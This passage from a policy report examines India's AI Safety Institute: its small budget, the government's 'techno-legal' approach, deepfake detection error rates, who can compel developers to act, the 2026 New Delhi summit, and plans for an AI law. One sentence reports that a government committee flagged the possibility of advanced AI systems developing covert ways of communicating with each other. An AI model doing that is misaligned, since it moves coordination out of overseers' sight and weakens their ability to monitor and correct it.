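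MeitY's breakdown gives only a five-year total for the pillar. Annual budgets and actual spending do not appear to be public, nor do the sizes of the thirteen grants. If IndiaAI divided the whole allocation equally among the projects, each would get about Rs 1.6 crore, with nothing left for the Institute.

Spread evenly, the allocation comes to about Rs 4.1 crore a year, or slightly less than half a million dollars at early 2025 exchange rates. The American institute's $10 million for 2024/25 was roughly twenty times as much. Indian salaries are lower and the Institute's partners are supposed to share the costs, so the difference in capacity is smaller than the difference in funding, though still very large.

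The pillar's average of Rs 4.1 crore could rent roughly four machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, leaving little for anything else. In MeitY's January 2025 price list, one such machine costs Rs 1,040 an hour on a one-year contract, or about Rs 0.9 crore for the year before any subsidy. Alternatively, the pillar could employ ten specialists at Rs 0.4 crore each. If it funded ten Cells that each cost Rs 1 crore a year, and the government paid half, the government's share would be Rs 5 crore, which is more than the average.

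The Mission's computing pillar could provide the chips, which would leave staff as the main constraint. Money on this scale can support university research, datasets and a decent programme of language tests on existing models, but MeitY would need to find much more if it wanted a laboratory like Britain's.

### Should India test frontier models?

Lalitagauri Kulkarni argues in Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) that India needs its own capacity to judge when such models are safe enough for Indian conditions. Her main example is from June 2026, when the United States imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required the company to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access, then restored it within two weeks to more than 100 trusted American companies and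 institutions. During that period, an Indian tester would presumably have needed approval from the US government as well as Anthropic.

The government has already run into this dependence. In July, a senior official said that India was negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using a restricted model to find security flaws (IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026)). India wanted to use the model to check its critical digital infrastructure, not to assess the model itself. But a country that cannot assess these systems has to rely on someone else's assessment of what they could do to its payments network.

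IT ministry sources took a more relaxed line in September, two weeks before Vatsa spoke. "We are not at the frontier end of it," they told the Press Trust of India, adding that India's aim was to build applications and models that work for its people (Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026)). The sources were explaining why India had no reason to join a pause in AI research. The argument is reasonable for that purpose, but it would be a poor one against testing, because applications built on foreign models inherit those models' faults. The sources also said they were concerned about safety and were tightening the rules for reporting cyber incidents.

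People in the industry disagree about regulation but much less about testing. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured calls for an independent regulator that could demand tests and delay a release. Padmanabhuni wants tests to cover Indian languages, accents, caste and religion even while India relies on foreign models. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian lab trains at frontier scale or a deployed system causes systemic harm. Until then, only uses such as hiring, credit and insurance would have binding rules. Mangalwedhe also considers independent testing the immediate priority.

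They are right about testing, but the phrase covers two different jobs. The first is testing unreleased frontier models, which takes more specialists than the pillar can afford and also raises problems of access and security. India would probably do better to seek a share in British or American tests than to attempt this alone on Rs 4 crore a year. The second is checking whether a chatbot already on sale in India gives dangerous answers in Odia, which takes a paid account, well-designed questions and people who read Odia.

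## The techno-legal approach and the 2026 AI Impact Summit

A test that finds dangerous answers in Odia protects people only if somebody can make the developer fix them. The government has not wanted to give the Institute that power. It prefers what it calls a techno-legal approach, which combines existing law with technical safeguards.

Vaishnaw used the term "techno-legal" for the Institute on the first day, according to the Press Information Bureau release of 30 January 2025, though MeitY's separate release does not include it. Eleven days later in Paris, Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, listed a techno-legal framework among India's priorities for AI policy, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Second India France AI Policy Roundtable* (2025). By September Vaishnaw was using the term to distinguish India from countries that "pass a law, and then believe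 that AI safety will come", as the Daily Excelsior reported.

Recent experience probably made the government more cautious about regulation. In March 2024 it ordered companies, with immediate effect, to get its permission before deploying certain AI models in India. It withdrew the order after sharp criticism and issued a new one, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

### Two meanings of "techno-legal"

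The fullest official definition of the techno-legal approach is in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which a committee appointed by MeitY published on 5 November 2025. The committee wanted to build legal requirements into a system's design, so that "digital architecture enforces what law requires". Its members included Amlan Mohanty, who had argued for an Indian institute in 2024.

Its main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system for sharing financial data. If a lender wants a customer's bank records, the customer must give permission, which the system records as a digital consent token. The bank releases the records only if the token covers the request. The committee thought a modified version could control the personal data that developers use to train AI models. It also acknowledged that privacy technology can make a model perform worse,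 and that controls on training data do little about what the model does afterwards.

Ministers use the term more loosely, to mean having both laws and tools. In December 2025 Prasada told parliament that India combines legal safeguards with technological solutions, and gave the example of government-funded research on deepfake detection (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). A deepfake detector estimates whether a video is fake but does not enforce anything, so a platform, a police officer or a judge still has to decide what to do.

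### What happens to a deepfake

Suppose a fraudster posts a fake video of a well-known Hyderabad doctor recommending a useless diabetes drug. The fraudster has probably already broken the Information Technology Act, which covers cheating by impersonation using a computer, and the criminal code, which covers forgery and defamation. The doctor can also complain to the platform. Under rules from 2021, platforms must act promptly against deepfakes and are liable if they fail in their duties, according to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine. Clifford Chance's *Artificial intelligence in 2026* notes that the government added labelling requirements for synthetic content and further takedown duties in February 2026.

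Technical tools can help in two ways. The company that makes a video generator can put a watermark in all its output, and the platform can read the watermark and label the video. This fails if the fraudster removes the watermark or uses a generator that doesn't add one. A detector looks for signs of fakery in the video itself, so it doesn't depend on a watermark, but it misses some fakes and flags some real videos.

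The effect of those mistakes depends on how the platform uses the detector. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine videos. If a platform scans a million videos, of which 1,000 are fake, the detector flags 950 fakes and 19,980 genuine videos. Fewer than 5% of the flagged videos are fake, so automatic removal would mostly take down genuine ones. If the platform instead checks only videos that people have complained about, and half of those are fake, about 98% of the flagged videos are fake, which makes the detector quite useful.

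Vaishnaw said at Davos in January 2026 that detectors should be accurate enough to withstand judicial scrutiny (News On AIR's *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026)). This is the right goal, but a court would need to know a detector's error rate for the kind of video in front of it. A detector that works on studio-quality video in English may do much worse on a compressed clip in Telugu. Measuring these error rates independently would be a good and fairly cheap job for the Institute.

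If the detector misses the fake, the doctor can still rely on the law, but has to find the video and complain while people are buying the drug. If it wrongly flags a genuine video, the owner can use the platform's complaints process. The Guidelines add no independent audit of the detector and no new right of appeal. The committee wanted liability to depend on each company's function, the level of risk and the care taken, but left the details for later.

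The labelling requirement also weakens Vaishnaw's contrast between a techno-legal approach and passing a law, because it is a technical safeguard that the law requires platforms to use. India made the rule under an existing act, which is quicker than passing a new one, but compliance is just as mandatory.

### The Institute's tasks

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* give the Institute a much longer list of tasks than the call for partners had. The committee wanted it to:

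- test and evaluate AI systems for risks
- draft standards, measures and testing methods
- explain how existing laws apply to AI
- train people and distribute safety tools
- study the likely effects of AI on jobs, privacy and competition
- send risk assessments and updates on industry compliance to the government
- represent India abroad

It also recommended adequate resources and a dedicated secretariat, without giving a budget.

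The committee was much clearer about risks than MeitY had been in January. It listed malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, loss of control, threats to national security and systemic risks such as market concentration, but not biological misuse. It also raised the possibility that advanced AI systems could develop covert ways of communicating with each other.

In January 2026 Sood's office published a white paper on the techno-legal framework. According to a summary by the Independent Directors Databank (2026), the paper argues that traditional "command-and-control" laws are insufficient for systems that adapt, spread quickly and cross borders. It describes the Institute as the main centre for "evaluating, testing, and ensuring the safety of AI systems deployed across sectors" (Lokmat Times' *India unveils "techno-legal" AI governance framework to balance innovation and risk* (2026)).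 The word "deployed" suggests that the Institute would test systems already in use rather than unreleased frontier models.

The white paper also proposes a national database of AI incidents, open to reports from companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society. The Guidelines committee wanted companies to be able to report their own failures without fear of penalties. This should produce more reports, though companies could still choose not to report embarrassing failures.

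### Who can make a developer do anything?

Both documents put the Institute among several bodies with different jobs. The table shows the arrangement in the Guidelines and the main powers under existing law.

| Body | Job | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | Coordinates policy between ministries and regulators | Issues guidelines, no enforcement powers of its own |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Advises the Group | None |
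| The Institute | Tests systems, drafts standards and gives advice | None |
| MeitY | Leads on AI policy | Makes rules for platforms under the IT Act |
| CERT-In, the computer emergency response team | Handles cyber incidents | Requires reports of cyber incidents within six hours |
| Data Protection Board | Enforces the data protection law | Investigates misuse of personal data |
| Sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India | Supervise their own industries | Bind the firms they regulate |

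The arrangement works best when an AI system has an obvious regulator. If a bank's loan model rejects too many women, the Institute could supply a fairness test and the Reserve Bank could act against the bank. The bank would then either press the developer to fix the model or switch to another supplier.

This approach works much less well for a general-purpose chatbot that gives patients the wrong dose of a drug in Odia, because the developer is not a bank, a telecoms company or a hospital. Consumer law might apply if the company had made misleading claims, but otherwise the Institute could only publish its results, inform the Governance Group and hope that the developer responded. If the chatbot were still unreleased, the Institute could not insist on seeing it. The committee advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless the regulators considered them necessary.

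Prasada gave parliament a more reassuring impression when he said that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But the Guidelines are voluntary, so they cannot themselves prohibit any deployment. He acknowledged in the same statement that they rely on existing laws and create no new oversight bodies with legal powers, so the restrictions are only as strong as the laws that already applied before November 2025.

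The new bodies also took time to set up. In February 2026, the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) still described the creation of both the Governance Group and the Institute as ongoing, and the government did not form a coordinating body until April.

### The summit in New Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, after earlier summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The government had announced it in July 2025 with a stated focus on making AI widely available and using it to solve practical problems. The Guidelines committee wanted the summit to produce "tangible outcomes", and thought India's balance between innovation and regulation could be useful to other countries in the Global South.

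The New Delhi agenda was very different from the one at Bletchley, where governments had discussed the dangers of frontier models. It still covered safety, and one working group was on Safe and Trusted AI, which is also the name of the pillar that houses the Institute. But the summit's declaration, like the earlier ones, was a political statement, so it could not give the Institute a right to test anyone's model.

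There is a good case for India's emphasis. A country needs computing power, data and engineers to test AI systems as well as to build them. The Guidelines committee made this point when it recommended wider access to computing and evaluation datasets for safety testing. For a health ministry in a poor country, a chatbot that works badly in the local language may also be a more pressing problem than a model that could help design a weapon. But access does not produce safety tests by itself. By the time of the summit, India had more than 38,000 subsidised GPUs and had spent very little on testing.

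The government's own summit material shows the same imbalance. On 15 February it published a summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* that begins with India's achievements in GPUs, datasets, supercomputers, students and data labs, but includes no safety tests among them. A later table names only MeitY and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, as existing institutions for AI governance. The Institute is in the next column, among the committee's recommendations, even though the Guidelines had called it "recently established" three months earlier.

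At the summit, Vaishnaw also applied the term "techno-legal" to compensating creators whose work AI companies use for training (Business Today's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Calls For Global Tech-Legal AI Framework* (2026)). By then the term covered deepfakes, bias, consent, unlearning and copyright. A term this broad helps explain a general preference, but it gives developers very little guidance on what to do.

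A month after the summit, New India Samachar reported that the Institute "is working to build AI safety, security, and trust" among its stakeholders. Others did the identifiable work. University teams, companies and non-profits carried out the funded projects, which IndiaAI had selected. A MeitY committee wrote the Guidelines, Sood's office produced the white paper, and in July MeitY published the Indian safety tests. The Institute may have helped with some of this, but none of it is evidence that the Institute operated as a separate organisation.

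### India and the international network

The network of AI safety institutes was one of the main diplomatic reasons for setting up an Indian institute. Its members share testing methods and run joint tests, which would be particularly useful to a country that cannot afford a large laboratory. India had not joined the statement of intent in Seoul and was not a founding member when the network began work in November 2024.

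The Guidelines do not show that this had changed a year later. The committee wrote that the Institute "should" anchor India's participation in the network, and listed representing India there among its suggested functions. The white paper also describes work with foreign institutes as something the Institute is expected to do. Neither signing the Bletchley Declaration nor hosting the summit conferred membership, so India most likely remained outside the network at the time of the summit.

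An institute without a director or its own staff would have had little to offer the network in any case. India's most obvious contribution would be MeitY's multilingual tests.

### From no new law to a promised one

In November 2025 the Guidelines committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". But it wanted to amend the IT Act to clarify who is responsible for AI systems, thought some voluntary measures could later become mandatory, and included new laws for emerging risks in its long-term plan.

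The assessment changed within a year. After some talk of legislation in July and August 2026, Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month. The paper would form the basis of a techno-legal regulatory framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Vaishnaw called safety the most important point but said industry would have to take the main responsibility for managing the risks (Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)).

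EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that on 23 October he went further and said the risks of AI now warranted a law. Thirteen months earlier, he had presented India's approach as an alternative to one. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, reported that consultation on the legislation would begin within weeks.

By 6 December the paper was a month late. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, and it came amid international concern about AI and encryption (Hindustan Times). The explanation is plausible, since a paper mainly about deepfakes would look dated if models could also weaken the encryption that protects bank payments. But waiting for the technology to stop changing is not workable, and a consultation paper only asks questions, so MeitY could publish it and add to it later.

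Supporters of voluntary rules argue that companies can adopt them quickly, regulators can learn from the results, and small Indian developers avoid the cost of compliance. The Guidelines committee proposed encouraging adoption through government certification, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products with some legal protection. Mangalwedhe's proposal for voluntary model rules is close to this position.

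Padmanabhuni's independent regulator and the Digital Empowerment Foundation's clearance committees would both be able to stop a product before it caused harm. Existing law mostly applies after the harm has occurred, and the victim has to identify it and work out who was responsible. In its summit-week summary, the government concedes part of this argument, acknowledging that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that companies need "meaningful pressure to comply".

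The two sides disagree mainly about general-purpose models, where the current arrangement has its widest gap. A short law could require the largest developers to give a government tester access and to report serious incidents, without making anyone apply for a licence. This would leave most of the techno-legal approach intact and spare small companies. The government would also have to finish setting up the Institute, because it would need staff who can run the tests.
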